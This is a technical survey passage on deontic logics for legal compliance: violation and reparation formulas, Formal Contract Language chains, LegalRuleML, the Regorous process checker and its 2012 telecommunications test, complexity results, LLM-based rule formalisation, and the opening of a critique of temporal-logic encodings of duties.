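Viol(a) records only that a has violated some obligation, not which one. This is a problem for recurring duties such as rent because, as Dignum and colleagues observe, the duty to pay by the end of the month is a new obligation each time. They considered giving each obligation a unique identifier, but this would hide how obligations relate to each other. Suppose someone owes a conference fee, and budget cuts then lead to a ban on paying for conferences. If the two norms have unrelated identifiers, the logic no longer detects that they conflict. Dignum and colleagues instead suggested giving each violation the same parameters as its obligation.

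Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, develop a logic of this kind for simulations of societies. Its basic formula, Viol, has a content and four labels: the norm, the agent, the time from which the norm applied, and the time of the violation. One version covers forbidden acts and another covers omissions. A tenant who misses the rent in May and June has two violations with different times. Each violation stays on record permanently, and separate formulas express whether the agent has repaired it and whether anyone has punished it. This solves a problem already noted in the earlier work, where violations were permanent and the logic could not show that someone had made up for one.

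At a deadline where a tenant has paid nothing since the previous one, the logic determines whether she has missed a payment by comparing the number of deadlines so far with the number of payments plus earlier violations. If she paid once in May and not in June, there have been two deadlines and one payment, so June is a violation. If she paid twice in May, the numbers match and there is no violation. An obligation can therefore be met in advance, which is reasonable for rent but would be wrong for a monthly safety inspection.

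The definition also uses counting to handle repairs. For each violation, it compares the number of repairs made since then with the number of violations unrepaired at that time. Suppose the tenant misses the payments for May and June and then makes one late payment. One payment is enough to repair the May violation, but the June violation needs two, so in effect the payment goes to the oldest debt.

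Mellema and Dignum's main example is a norm against littering in a plaza, and it shows how a sanction can depend on a particular breach:

1. A person who drops litter in the plaza violates the first norm. The repair is to pick it up.
2. That violation activates a second norm, under which the person must pick up the litter before leaving the plaza.
3. Picking it up in time repairs the violation and deactivates the second norm. Leaving without doing so violates the second norm, and the punishment is a fine.

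Each new piece of litter creates a violation with its own time and activates the second norm again. A violation can also create duties for other people. In the same example, a bystander must call out the litterer, and a third person must call out a bystander who says nothing.

The formulas do not fully link the two norms. The second norm has to refer to the time of the particular violation that activated it, but the formulas provide no proper way to pass that time from one norm to the other. Mellema and Dignum use an assignment of values outside the formulas and expect this to be easier to manage in an implementation. They also leave open whether their logic is decidable.

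The logic also has trouble with overlapping duties. Its definition of an obligation, adapted from the repaired one above, requires that no new violation of the same norm occurs before the deadline. As Mellema and Dignum point out, a tenant therefore has no obligation to pay June's rent until she has paid May's or May's deadline has passed. This matters little for rent, but a supplier that receives two complaints on the same day may have to acknowledge them by different deadlines, and both obligations hold at the same time. A modeller would therefore have to treat each complaint as falling under its own norm.

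## Formal Contract Language and its chains of reparations

The logics of time need extra labels to show which duty a violation belongs to. Formal Contract Language (FCL) more simply writes a duty and its remedies in a single rule, where the position of each remedy shows which breach it applies to. FCL combines two older logics. Defeasible logic, whose rules can have exceptions, determines which duties apply. The logic of violations joins a duty to its reparation with the operator ⊗, which Governatori and Rotolo (2006) introduced in *Logic of Violations*.

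### Rules and exceptions

An FCL rule has the form a₁, …, aₙ ⇒ c. If all the conditions on the left hold, c follows unless a conflicting rule prevents it. Some rules define terms, as in one of Governatori's examples, where a customer who has spent more than 1,000 dollars is a premium customer. Other rules create obligations or permissions.

When two rules conflict, a priority between them can settle which one prevails. Lam and Hashmi (2017), in *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML*, illustrate this with a sample contract for the supply of an application server, which includes these rules about discounts:

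- r1: special order ⇒ no discount
- r2: premium customer ⇒ discount
- r3: goods in a promotion ⇒ no discount

Here r3 has priority over r2, and r2 over r1. A premium customer therefore gets a discount on a special order, but not on goods in a promotion. If neither r1 nor r2 had priority over the other, a premium customer's special order would trigger both, and neither "discount" nor "no discount" would follow. In basic defeasible logic, the time needed to compute every conclusion is proportional to the size of the rule set.

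Duties can have exceptions in the same way. The contract puts a 5% surcharge on special orders but exempts premium customers. Lam and Hashmi encode the exemption as a stronger rule that forbids the surcharge. This seems excessive, because an exemption removes a duty without creating the opposite one. Defeasible logic has a better tool for this case, the *defeater*, a rule that can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.

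Priorities and defeaters handle exceptions. For breaches, FCL uses ⊗.

### The licence rule

In FCL, [P] marks a permission and [OM] marks a maintenance obligation. The markers for achievement obligations start with OA, followed by P if the obligation is preemptive or NP if it isn't, and then by P if it is perdurant or NP if it isn't. The duty to acknowledge an emailed complaint is non-preemptive and perdurant, so its marker is [OANPP]. The marker does not include the two-day limit, which has to come from an event in the trace or from the wording of the literal.

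Governatori's example of a chain concerns restaurants that sell alcohol:

`restaurant, [P]sell_alcohol ⇒ [OM]show_license ⊗ [OAPNP]pay_fine`

The rule's conditions are that the business is a restaurant and that it has permission to sell alcohol. (FCL allows permissions and obligations as conditions, but not whole chains.) If both conditions hold, the restaurant must keep its licence on display, and if it ever fails to, it must pay a fine. Paying the fine repairs the violation. If the restaurant doesn't pay, the violation stays unrepaired because the chain contains no further duty. The rule doesn't cover a restaurant that sells alcohol without permission, so a complete set of rules would need another rule for that case.

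The marker on the fine looks like a mistake. It makes the duty to pay preemptive, but Governatori explains that the restaurant cannot pay the fine before the violation, so the marker should be [OANPNP]. With the published marker, a checker would also count payments made at earlier steps, so a fine paid for last year's violation would settle this year's too.

### An unpaid invoice

Clause 6.1 of the contract in Lam and Hashmi makes payment due in full on receipt of the invoice. It adds 5% interest if the purchaser has not paid within 7 days of the invoice date, and another 1.5% if the purchaser has not paid within the next 15 days. They encode it as a chain of three duties, which in words is:

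goods, invoice ⇒ pay within 7 days ⊗ pay with 5% interest ⊗ pay with 6.5% interest

For an invoice of $1,000, the purchaser owes $1,000 until day 7, $1,050 until day 22 and $1,065 after that. The clause sets no final date for the last payment, so a checker could never report that the purchaser had missed it. Suppose the parties add a final date of day 60. The possible outcomes are then:

| What the purchaser does | Duties violated | Strongly compliant? | Weakly compliant? |
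|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $1,000 on day 5 | none | yes | yes |
| Pays $1,050 on day 15 | first | no | yes |
| Pays $1,065 on day 40 | first and second | no | yes |
| Pays nothing by day 60 | all three | no | no |

The first row depends on how the clause is encoded. The clause makes payment due on receipt, so one could also argue that a purchaser who pays on day 5 is in breach for five days but owes no interest.

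Part payment is harder to model. Suppose the purchaser sends $1,000 on day 15, without the interest. The payment misses the first duty's deadline and is less than the second duty requires, so on day 22 the purchaser violates the second duty too. The third duty then requires payment with 6.5% interest, and the chain does not deduct the $1,000 already received. To handle this case, the modeller would have to replace the three literals with rules that calculate a balance.

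### When a violation counts as repaired

The verdicts in the last column come from the recursive definition of a repaired violation. The purchaser who pays on day 40 has fulfilled the third duty, and this repairs the violation of the second. Because that violation is repaired, the violation of the first counts as repaired too.

Governatori also mentions a stricter version, in which a reparation counts only if the bearer never violated it. The payment on day 40 then repairs the second violation but not the first, so the trace is not weakly compliant. The lenient version seems right for invoices, because the last payment covers everything the earlier ones would have. The strict version suits chains whose later remedies are worth less. If a firm must repair faulty goods, or else refund the price, or else apologise, few customers would accept that the apology made up for the faulty goods.

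Taken literally, the definition gives the wrong result for the purchaser who never pays. It counts a violation as repaired if every one of its reparations is either unviolated or itself repaired. The third duty has no reparations, so its violation trivially meets this condition and counts as repaired. The second and first violations then count as repaired too, which makes the trace weakly compliant. Governatori clearly intends the opposite, since he writes that a process with uncompensated violations is not compliant. He also defines a *compensable* obligation as one that has at least one reparation, with all its reparations in force at some point in the trace. An implementation should also require that the violated obligation is compensable.

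If an unfinished trace ends on day 15 with nothing paid, the purchaser has violated the first duty but not yet the second, so the first violation already counts as repaired. The algorithm Governatori describes has a separate category for pending obligations, which a monitor should use here instead of reporting weak compliance.

Some breaches require two remedies at once. Under clause 5.2 of the sample contract, a supplier that does not replace damaged goods within three working days must refund the purchaser and pay a penalty of $1,000. This takes two rules, one with the chain "replace ⊗ refund" and the other with "replace ⊗ pay penalty". The single chain "replace ⊗ refund ⊗ pay penalty" would wrongly make the penalty due only if the supplier failed to refund. With two rules, a supplier that refunds the price but withholds the penalty has an unrepaired violation under the second rule.

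When Governatori describes his compliance checker, he calls a process "weakly compliant" if at least one of its traces is compliant, but elsewhere in the same paper he calls this partial compliance.

### Merging clauses into a chain

Contracts often put a duty in one clause and the remedy in another. The invoice terms could appear as three separate rules:

1. invoice ⇒ pay within 7 days
2. invoice, not paid within 7 days ⇒ pay with 5% interest
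3. invoice, not paid within 7 days, not paid with 5% interest ⇒ pay with 6.5% interest

The introduction rule for ⊗ merges them. In its simplest form, with Γ and Δ standing for any sets of conditions, it is:

From Γ ⇒ B and Δ, ¬B ⇒ C, infer Γ, Δ ⇒ B ⊗ C.

Rules 1 and 2 give a chain of two duties. Rule 3 can add a third duty because the general form of the introduction rule allows the later clause to depend on the failure of several duties in a row.

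Governatori and Rotolo arrive at this rule by moving a condition across the arrow. In many logics, A, ¬B ⇒ C is equivalent to A ⇒ B, C, where the comma on the right means "or". In classical logic the order of B and C does not matter, so paying on time and paying late with interest would be equally good. Governatori and Rotolo drop the principle that allows reordering on the right, which makes the "or" ordered, so that C becomes due only if B fails.

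A merged rule makes the clauses it came from redundant, so a program can remove repetition from a contract. It can drop a clause that has the same conditions as a longer chain and requires the chain's first duty. It can also drop a clause that has those conditions, also requires that the first few duties have failed, and then imposes the next one. For example, a payment schedule that repeats the 5% charge adds nothing to the chain. If the schedule sets the charge at 8%, the chain does not cover it, so merging yields a second chain and the drafter can see that one breach has two different remedies.

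If a duty appears twice in a chain, the logic drops the second occurrence, so "acknowledge the complaint, or else acknowledge the complaint" reduces to "acknowledge the complaint". A drafter who wants late acknowledgement to be a reparation therefore needs two literals, such as "acknowledged within two days" and "acknowledged late". In a chain of the form A ⊗ ¬A, failing to do A is the remedy for not doing A. Governatori and Rotolo treat such chains as always fulfilled, so they require nothing.

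There is also an elimination rule, for chains that agree on the first duty but then make opposite demands:

From Γ ⇒ A ⊗ B ⊗ C and Δ ⇒ A ⊗ ¬B ⊗ D, infer Γ, Δ ⇒ A ⊗ C.

Suppose one clause requires a supplier that delivers late to telephone the customer or else give a discount. Another clause forbids the late supplier to telephone and requires a written apology if it does. The elimination rule yields a duty to give the discount after any late delivery. Swapping the two clauses also yields a duty to apologise after any late delivery. This seems too much, since a supplier that telephones has satisfied the first clause and owes only the apology. The rule looks safe when the second chain has no remedy after ¬B (here, the duty not to telephone), because the supplier can then satisfy both clauses only by not telephoning and giving the discount.

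Chains can also be split into ordinary rules again, which is how Lam and Hashmi prepare them for a reasoning program. The first two of the resulting invoice rules are:

- invoice ⇒ obligation to pay within 7 days
- invoice, obligation to pay within 7 days, not paid within 7 days ⇒ obligation to pay with 5% interest

The second rule requires that the purchaser did not pay and also that the purchaser was obliged to pay, a condition the separate contract clause lacked. Suppose another clause suspends the duty to pay while the parties are disputing the invoice. A purchaser who withholds payment during the dispute would owe interest under the separate clause but not under the split chain, because there was no duty to pay. The split chain therefore distinguishes exceptions from breaches, as a compliance language should.

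It is less clear how much ⊗ adds to what a logic can express. *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) shows that a substantial fragment of the logics that grew out of the 2006 system can be translated into classical modal logic, which has an obligation operator but no ⊗. Within that fragment, ⊗ seems to be mainly shorthand for several ordinary formulas.

### Process structure and the timing of reparations

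The 2006 logic has neither types of obligation nor times. In 2010 its two inventors extended FCL into Process Compliance Logic, whose chains can contain the types of obligation that the markers distinguish. The extension covers duties about the structure of a process (which tasks it contains and in what order) as well as duties about the tasks' effects.

Structural duties need little new notation, because, as Governatori notes, a literal in FCL can stand for a task as well as for a state of affairs. Take a bank that must check a customer's identity before it opens an account. One way to write this is as a prohibition that another rule ends once the bank has made the check:

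`application ⇒ [OM]¬open_account ⊗ [OANPNP]freeze_account`

If the bank opens the account too early, it must freeze the account. FCL has mechanisms for ending an obligation, and the prohibition on opening the account needs one. Without such a mechanism, the bank could never open the account, even after checking carefully.

The order of duties in a chain also does not determine how long the bearer has to fulfil each one. Governatori and Rotolo (2011), in *Justice Delayed Is Justice Denied*, add time to the logic of violations so that reparations, like other duties, can have deadlines. In the invoice example, the literal "pay with 5% interest" is true whenever the purchaser pays $1,050. Without a deadline, paying that amount on day 30 would fulfil the second duty, although the purchaser owes $1,065 by then. With a deadline of day 22, the payment would be too late to repair the violation.

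The start of the period depends on the type of duty the bearer violated. The restaurant owes its fine as soon as the licence is missing, because the display duty is a maintenance obligation. The purchaser owes no interest until the 7 days are over, even if it is obvious on day 3 that the purchaser won't pay.

### What a chain leaves open

A chain does not specify whether the bearer still owes the first duty after breaking it. Governatori and Rotolo argue that a norm stays in force when someone violates it, and that it would be odd for a violation to cancel an obligation, whereas the rule that birds fly does not apply to a bird that cannot. But a norm can stay in force, in the sense that the breach stays on record, without the bearer still having to perform. A supplier that has refunded the price of damaged goods should not have to replace them as well. A restaurant that has paid its fine,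 however, should surely put its licence back on the wall. For achievement obligations, the perdurant marker shows whether the duty must still be performed after a violation. The marker [OM] has no such letter, so the licence rule does not specify whether the restaurant must still display its licence.

Chains do not show who must repair the breach either. Lam and Hashmi can name the parties in a literal, as in `pay(purchaser, receivedReceipt, supplier)`, but ⊗ works the same way whatever the names. In their sample contract, clause 5.3 entitles the purchaser to charge the supplier $100 for every hour of late delivery if the conditions in clauses 4.1 or 4.2 are not met. But those clauses require the purchaser to follow the supplier's price list and submit a purchase order within 7 days. The cross-reference is probably a mistake, since as written the purchaser could profit from its own breach.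 Encoding the clause as "submit order ⊗ pay $100 per hour" hides the mistake, because the chain doesn't show that the purchaser must submit the order and the supplier must pay.

Governatori and Rotolo consider it acceptable to breach a norm and submit to its sanction, though complying is closer to the ideal. They cite the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, who held that a legal obligation is a norm that stipulates a sanction. This view works well for the invoice, where the supplier has agreed in advance to be paid late at a price. It works less well for the restaurant, because it leaves little difference between a fine for hiding the licence and a fee for permission to hide it.

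The same view shapes how the 2006 logic detects conflicts. Two norms with opposite contents conflict only if their conditions can hold together and neither norm has a reparation. Suppose one regulation requires a firm to keep customer records for seven years, with a fine for violations, and another requires it to delete them on request. The logic finds no conflict because the firm can delete the records and pay the fine, but a lawyer reviewing the regulations would still want to know that the two requirements clash.

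The introduction rule makes this worse by turning every contrary-to-duty obligation into a reparation. If a firm must protect its customers' data, and must tell the regulator when it fails to, the rule merges these into "protect data ⊗ tell the regulator". A firm that leaks the data and reports the leak is then weakly compliant, although the report does nothing for the customers. In Chisholm's example, the rule would treat Jones not telling his neighbours he is coming as a reparation for not helping them. The safest response is to merge only clauses that someone has identified as remedies, and always report strong and weak compliance separately.

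### LegalRuleML

LegalRuleML is a format for exchanging legal rules between programs, developed by the standards body OASIS. It is based on XML, which marks each part of a document with a named tag. A LegalRuleML document contains metadata about the legal sources, statements that express the rules, and a context section that links the two, since the same rule may have different interpretations in different jurisdictions or at different times. Lam and Hashmi translate its statements into defeasible rules with ⊗, and the main elements correspond as follows:

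| In the rules | In LegalRuleML |
|---|---|
| Rule that defines a term | `ConstitutiveStatement` |
| Rule that creates a duty | `PrescriptiveStatement` |
| Priority of one rule over another | `OverrideStatement` |
| Type of obligation | `Association` that links the obligation to a definition of its type |
| Duties after the first ⊗ | `SuborderList` inside a `PenaltyStatement` |
| Link between a duty and its remedies | `ReparationStatement` |

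For the invoice, a prescriptive statement contains the duty to pay within 7 days. A separate penalty statement lists payment with 5% interest and then payment with 6.5% interest. Each duty in the list holds only if the bearer has violated all those before it. A reparation statement connects the penalty to the original duty, and the translator builds the chain by appending the penalty list to the first rule. LegalRuleML is not meant to be executed directly, so Lam and Hashmi added a two-way translation to SPINdle, an existing program for defeasible reasoning.

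In LegalRuleML, a drafter can also make a rule depend on a violation without presenting the new duty as a remedy. The `Violation` element can appear among the conditions of any rule and refers to the broken duty or rule. A drafter can use it for the duty to tell the regulator about a data leak and leave out the reparation statement, so that reporting the leak does not repair it. The introduction rule for ⊗ loses this distinction. It is also easy to lose in translation, because when Lam and Hashmi split a chain into ordinary rules, a reparation becomes a rule with a violation among its conditions, just like the duty to report. The translated rules would need an additional label to distinguish reparations from such duties.

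The translation has another problem when a `Violation` element refers to a whole rule instead of a single duty. Lam and Hashmi count the rule as violated either when its first duty is in force and unfulfilled or when the rule does not apply. If a contract required the purchaser to notify its bank whenever it violated the payment rule, the duty to notify would arise even when the supplier had sent no invoice. Removing the second case would fix this.

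## Checking a telecommunications code with Regorous

Regorous is a program that checks business processes against rules written in Formal Contract Language (FCL). It takes a flowchart of annotated tasks as input and evaluates the rules with SPINdle, the reasoning program that Lam and Hashmi connected to LegalRuleML. Governatori describes how Regorous works and reports a test on the complaint-handling section of the Australian telecommunications code.

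### How the check works

Regorous generates every trace of the process and goes through each one task by task. At each task it does the following:

1. It adds the task's effects to the state, in place of any earlier ones they contradict.
2. It passes the state to SPINdle, which works out from the rules which duties start at this task.
3. It adds these duties to the ones still open from the previous task.
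4. It classifies each duty as fulfilled, violated or pending, and checks whether the bearer has repaired any violations.

Suppose a supplier handles a disputed bill in four tasks. It receives the customer's email and starts an investigation, then acknowledges the complaint. After that, one team resolves the complaint and another sends a demand for payment. The teams work independently, so either task can come first and the process has two traces. In the trace below, the demand comes first.

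| Task | Change in State | Duties that start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive complaint | complaint unresolved, under investigation | acknowledge; send no demand | both pending |
| Acknowledge complaint | acknowledged | none | duty to acknowledge fulfilled |
| Send demand | demand sent | none | ban on demands violated |
| Resolve complaint | "resolved" replaces "unresolved" | none | ban ends, violation stays on record |

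In the other trace, the supplier resolves the complaint first, so the ban has ended by the time the demand goes out and there is no violation. Regorous reports the traces, tasks, rules and obligations involved in each failure, so an analyst could see that the flowchart has to place the demand after the resolution.

Regorous accepts a process if every trace is at least weakly compliant. Here only one of the two traces passes, so the process is partially compliant.

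The result also depends on the annotations. If nobody has recorded that the second team's letter counts as a demand for payment, Regorous does not apply the ban to it and accepts both traces.

### The 2012 test

Governatori's team ran the test in May and June 2012, before the code took effect on 1 September. From April 2013, operators had to attest every year that they complied with it.

The team translated the complaint-handling section into FCL by hand. The section has about 100 paragraphs and uses about 120 defined terms. The translation contains 223 propositions, 7 priorities between rules, and 176 rules, 33 of which only define terms that other rules use. According to Governatori, the translation required every feature of FCL.

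The same duty can arise under several different conditions, so he counts both the distinct duties and their total occurrences:

| Type of obligation | Distinct duties | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | 5 | 5 |
| Achievement, preemptive | 41 | 46 |
| Achievement, non-preemptive | 49 | 64 |
| Maintenance | 11 | 13 |

Only 5 of the 90 achievement obligations are non-perdurant, so a supplier that misses a deadline must usually still do what was required. Because most of the duties are achievement obligations, software that can only block actions could enforce little of this section of the code.

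The team worked with one company subject to the code. The company had no formal models of its processes, so its domain experts and the developers created them together. The experts knew the code but had never used process modelling software. They first modelled the existing processes, and Regorous found several areas that didn't comply with the new code. The company already knew about some of these, but others were new to its business analysts and turned out to be genuine problems. In the second part of the test, the team corrected the processes and added a few that the code newly required.

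This produced six models. Regorous could check five of them in seconds. The largest had 41 tasks and 12 decision points, 11 with two options and one with three. Its shortest path had 6 tasks, and its longest path had 22 tasks without loops and 33 with two loops. Checking this model took about 40 seconds on a laptop.

The test shows that FCL can represent a substantial piece of real regulation and that the check is fast enough for one company's processes. It is much weaker evidence that Regorous finds more problems than people do. The developers ran the test themselves, with a single partner and no comparison group. Analysts who had drawn the same flowcharts and gone through the code clause by clause might have found the same problems without the software. Governatori doesn't report how many problems Regorous found, what they were, or any figures for false alarms or missed violations.

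### Why checking is hard in general

Regorous can check a single trace quickly, but the number of traces can grow exponentially with the size of the process. If every run of the largest model went through all 12 decisions in turn, there would be 2¹¹ × 3 = 6,144 combinations, and each further two-way decision would double that number. In the real model, some paths skip most of the decisions. Parallel tasks can add even more traces, since ten tasks that can happen in any order have 3,628,800 possible orders. A loop can produce infinitely many traces unless the program limits the repetitions.

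Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, in *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, give strong reasons to think that even a method that avoids listing the traces would not be fast in every case. They study a simpler problem than the one Regorous solves, without loops, reparations or perdurant obligations. They also assume that the process is *structured*, meaning that its choices and parallel blocks nest properly inside each other. Many real processes fit this assumption. In a collection of 604 models published with the business software SAP, 406 are structured and another 78 can be converted.

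They first show that deciding partial compliance is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a program can quickly verify a proposed solution, and NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve an NP-complete problem quickly in all cases. For partial compliance, the proposed solution is a single trace, which a program can check in time roughly proportional to the number of tasks times the number of duties.

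The proof turns a known NP-complete problem into a compliance problem. The known problem is to decide whether a network of one-way roads has a route that visits every place exactly once, called a Hamiltonian path. Suppose there are three places, with roads only from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. The corresponding process is built as follows:

- Each place becomes a task, and the three tasks can happen in any order.
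- Each task makes the literal for its own place true and the literals for the other places false, so the state always shows the current place.
- Each missing road becomes a punctual duty. For example, there is no road from 1 to 3, so a trace that is at place 1 must not be at place 3 in the next step.
- A last task that belongs to no place follows the other three, so that the duties triggered by the final visit are always met.

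Four roads are missing, so there are four duties. Of the six possible orders, only 1, 2, 3 violates no duty. In general, the process has a compliant trace exactly when the network has a complete route. Building the process takes little time, so a fast test for partial compliance would also give a fast test for complete routes.

Deciding whether a process is fully compliant is *coNP-complete*, which means that deciding whether some trace contains a violation is NP-complete. The proof uses a different known problem, deciding whether a logical formula is true for all values of its variables. For each variable, the process chooses between a task that makes it true and a task that makes it false. A final task then triggers a single duty, which requires the formula to be true. Each combination of choices corresponds to one row of the formula's truth table, so the process is fully compliant exactly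 when the formula is true in every row. With 20 variables there are more than a million rows. The proof needs only one duty, so a short regulation does not guarantee a fast check.

Colombo Tosatto (2015), in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, extends the analysis to obligations with reparations and finds that both results still hold. He also finds that the process model and the regulations are each manageable alone, and that the problem becomes hard only when a program has to handle them together.

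Some earlier methods are faster because they leave out part of the problem. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues point out that two of them compute the effects of parallel branches separately and ignore the order in which tasks from different branches occur. These two methods would be unreliable for the disputed bill, where the violation depends on whether the demand or the resolution comes first.

### A case with a fast solution

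*Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020) shows that a program can decide full compliance in polynomial time if the process is structured and has no loops, and if the trigger, requirement and deadline of each duty are each a single literal. The condition on literals excludes duties that depend on a compound formula like the one in the previous proof. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

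Their method looks for a violation without generating the traces. For an achievement obligation, a violation is a trigger followed by a deadline, with the required literal missing in between. The program represents the process as a tree, with tasks as leaves and sequences, choices and parallel blocks as branching points. It evaluates the leaves first, then combines the results up the tree to the root.

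The same restriction doesn't make partial compliance easy, because the duties in the route proof already have single literals as their triggers and requirements. One broken duty is enough to disprove full compliance, so a program can search for a violation of each duty separately. But to prove partial compliance, it has to find one trace that meets all the duties, and a trace that meets one duty may break another.

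The restriction to single literals is severe for a text like the telecommunications code. The ban on credit management applies only if the complaint is unresolved, the supplier knows this, and someone is investigating. A modeller could use one literal for all three conditions and attach it to the right tasks by hand. This works only if earlier events in the trace don't affect whether the conditions hold at a task, because a task has the same annotation in every trace.

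The hardness results also concern the worst case. The 40-second check suggests that listing the traces can be good enough for a process of moderate size. In the 2012 test, translating the code probably took far more work than checking compliance.

### Translating the code with language models

Someone also has to update the rules when the law changes, as it did when complaint handling moved into ACMA's 2018 standard. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (Horner, Mateis, and colleagues including Governatori, 2025) tests whether language models can translate legal text into rules. A first version, *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, appeared in 2026 in the proceedings of a 2025 workshop.

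The test used 22 passages from clauses 8.2.1(a) to (c) of the same telecommunications code. The models received instructions and a few worked examples, and had to produce rules such as:

`complaint(X), resolution(X) ⇒ [O] informResolution(X)`

This means that if there is a complaint and a resolution, the supplier must inform the customer of the resolution. Horner and colleagues compared the output with 52 rules written by experts. A generated rule matched fully if both its conditions and its duty had the same meaning as those of an expert rule. In the table, precision is the share of generated rules that matched fully, and recall is the share of expert rules that a model reproduced.

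| Method | Rules generated | Full matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o after further training | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 for terms, then GPT-4o for rules | 44 | 29 | 66% | 56% |

When a model received all the passages at once, it often merged several facts into one rule, which explains the low recall in the third row. The further training in the fourth row used 44 other passages with expert rules. One round helped, but more rounds made the results worse because the model began to fit those passages too closely. Horner and colleagues tried three training setups and measured each on the 22 test passages after every round, so the best score is probably somewhat too high. An older system that didn't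 use large language models reached 59% precision and 67% recall on this part of the code, but its developers counted only 36 expert rules, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Even the best result would be risky to use without review. Of the 52 expert rules, the model reproduced 36 fully and 5 with the right duty but different conditions. The other 11 had no counterpart. If a rule is missing, Regorous does not check for violations of it and so reports none. An unnecessary rule is less dangerous because it leads to a false alarm that somebody can investigate.

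The models labelled every term correctly as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. But the labels don't distinguish achievement from maintenance obligations, and each rule has only one consequence, so there are no chains of reparations. Horner and colleagues also left out priorities between rules, because these are rare in the data. A person would have to add the obligation types, reparation chains and priorities before Regorous could use the output.

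Most of the errors Horner and colleagues describe concern the links between rules. The experts used one term, `resolvable15Days(X)`, wherever the code refers to resolving a complaint within 15 days. The models used several, including `resolveIn15Days(X)` and `resolvedBy15Days(X)`, which a reasoning program treats as unrelated. Showing a model the terms it had already used made it reuse them more often, but also in the wrong places. Cross-references caused a similar problem. One clause allows a supplier to close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after it has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a term for "clause 8.2.1(c) complied with", but no rule made it true. Horner and colleagues suggest grouping similar terms before writing the rules and adding a final step that checks the references.

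The scores partly underestimate the models, because each expert rule could match only one generated rule. For one passage, the experts wrote three rules and the models typically wrote six, which were more detailed, so the extra rules counted as errors. In another case, the code requires a supplier to explain its priorities to customers who are unhappy with the timeframe and to those who ask for urgent treatment, but the expert rules missed the second group. Some models lost points for covering both groups.

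One of the worked examples in the prompt also contains a doubtful rule. The original clause forbids suppliers not covered by the Privacy Act from disclosing personal information about a complaint, except for information the industry's ombudsman needs. The example turns this exception into a duty to disclose whenever the ombudsman asks. It also leaves out the condition about the Privacy Act, so the duty applies even to suppliers that the clause doesn't cover.

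Experts also disagree about how to encode the same text. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. When they worked independently, about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After they settled on a common set of terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. The best model's 69% recall is higher, but it comes from a different text, and the model had trained on rules from the same collection as the test rules. A high score may therefore come from learning one group's coding habits as much as from interpreting the law correctly.

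GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. Research on several of the remaining problems continued in 2026. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) examines exceptions inside other exceptions, which language models often skip while still giving a plausible answer. It proposes an intermediate tree that links each exception to the rule it limits and to its source text in the law. Kaewsawee and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyKG*, translate institutional policies into SHACL, a language for checking data against constraints. They record which rules override others, but leave reasoning with these overrides to a later program. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) uses AI agents to formalize European data protection law and has people verify the results.

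Since experts write different rules for the same text, it seems better to test the rules' conclusions than to compare the rules with one expert's version. *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, by Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, does this with example scenarios. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) goes further by taking the correct answers from records outside the system, in a study of which Korean companies count as small or medium-sized. For the telecommunications code, past decisions on complaints could serve as those records. If the rules yield no violation in a case where the regulator found one, they need correcting, whether a person or a language model wrote them.

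## The privacy-act dispute over linear temporal logic

Regorous uses rules designed for legal reasoning. Several rival tools use linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists adopted in the 1970s to verify programs. LTL describes a single course of events, one step at a time, without the branching futures of the 2004 deadline operator. Besides X, "at the next step", it adds these operators to propositional logic:

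- F p: p is true now or at some later step
- G p: p is true now and at every later step
- p U q: q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that
- p W q: the same, except that q may never come true, in which case p stays true forever

For example, ¬receipt W payment means that a shop sends no receipt before the customer pays. Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues note in *Evaluating Compliance* (2018) that the same formula can be used to check the log of a finished run or to verify a whole system in advance. Mature model checkers exist for this kind of verification.

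In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) argues that the resemblance between LTL operators and duties is misleading. G resembles a maintenance obligation and F an achievement obligation, so duties, too, look easy to translate. Governatori also observes that two of the LTL tools, MoBuCom and Compass, mostly check only whether tasks happen in the right order.

### An invented privacy act

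Governatori's argument uses a fictional act modelled on Australia's privacy principles. In slightly shortened form, it has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information unless a court order authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

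The act defines personal and medical information so that they do not overlap. In the formulas, A means that a firm collects personal information, B that it destroys this information before accessing it, C that it has a court order, and D that it collects medical information.

Suppose a firm without a court order collects both kinds of information at once, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the first breach. But the firm never had permission to collect personal information, so section 3 prohibited it from collecting medical information, and the act provides no remedy for that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal. His verdicts for the possible situations are:

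| Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Court order | compliant |
| No court order, firm collects nothing | compliant |
| No court order, firm collects only personal information and destroys it unread | weakly compliant |
| No court order, firm collects personal information and does not destroy it unread | not compliant |
| No court order, firm collects medical information | not compliant |

### Four formulas and a trace

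Governatori writes the prohibition of A as G¬A. Deontic logic usually defines permission as the absence of a duty to the contrary, so permission to do A becomes ¬G¬A. In LTL this is equivalent to FA, which means A will happen.

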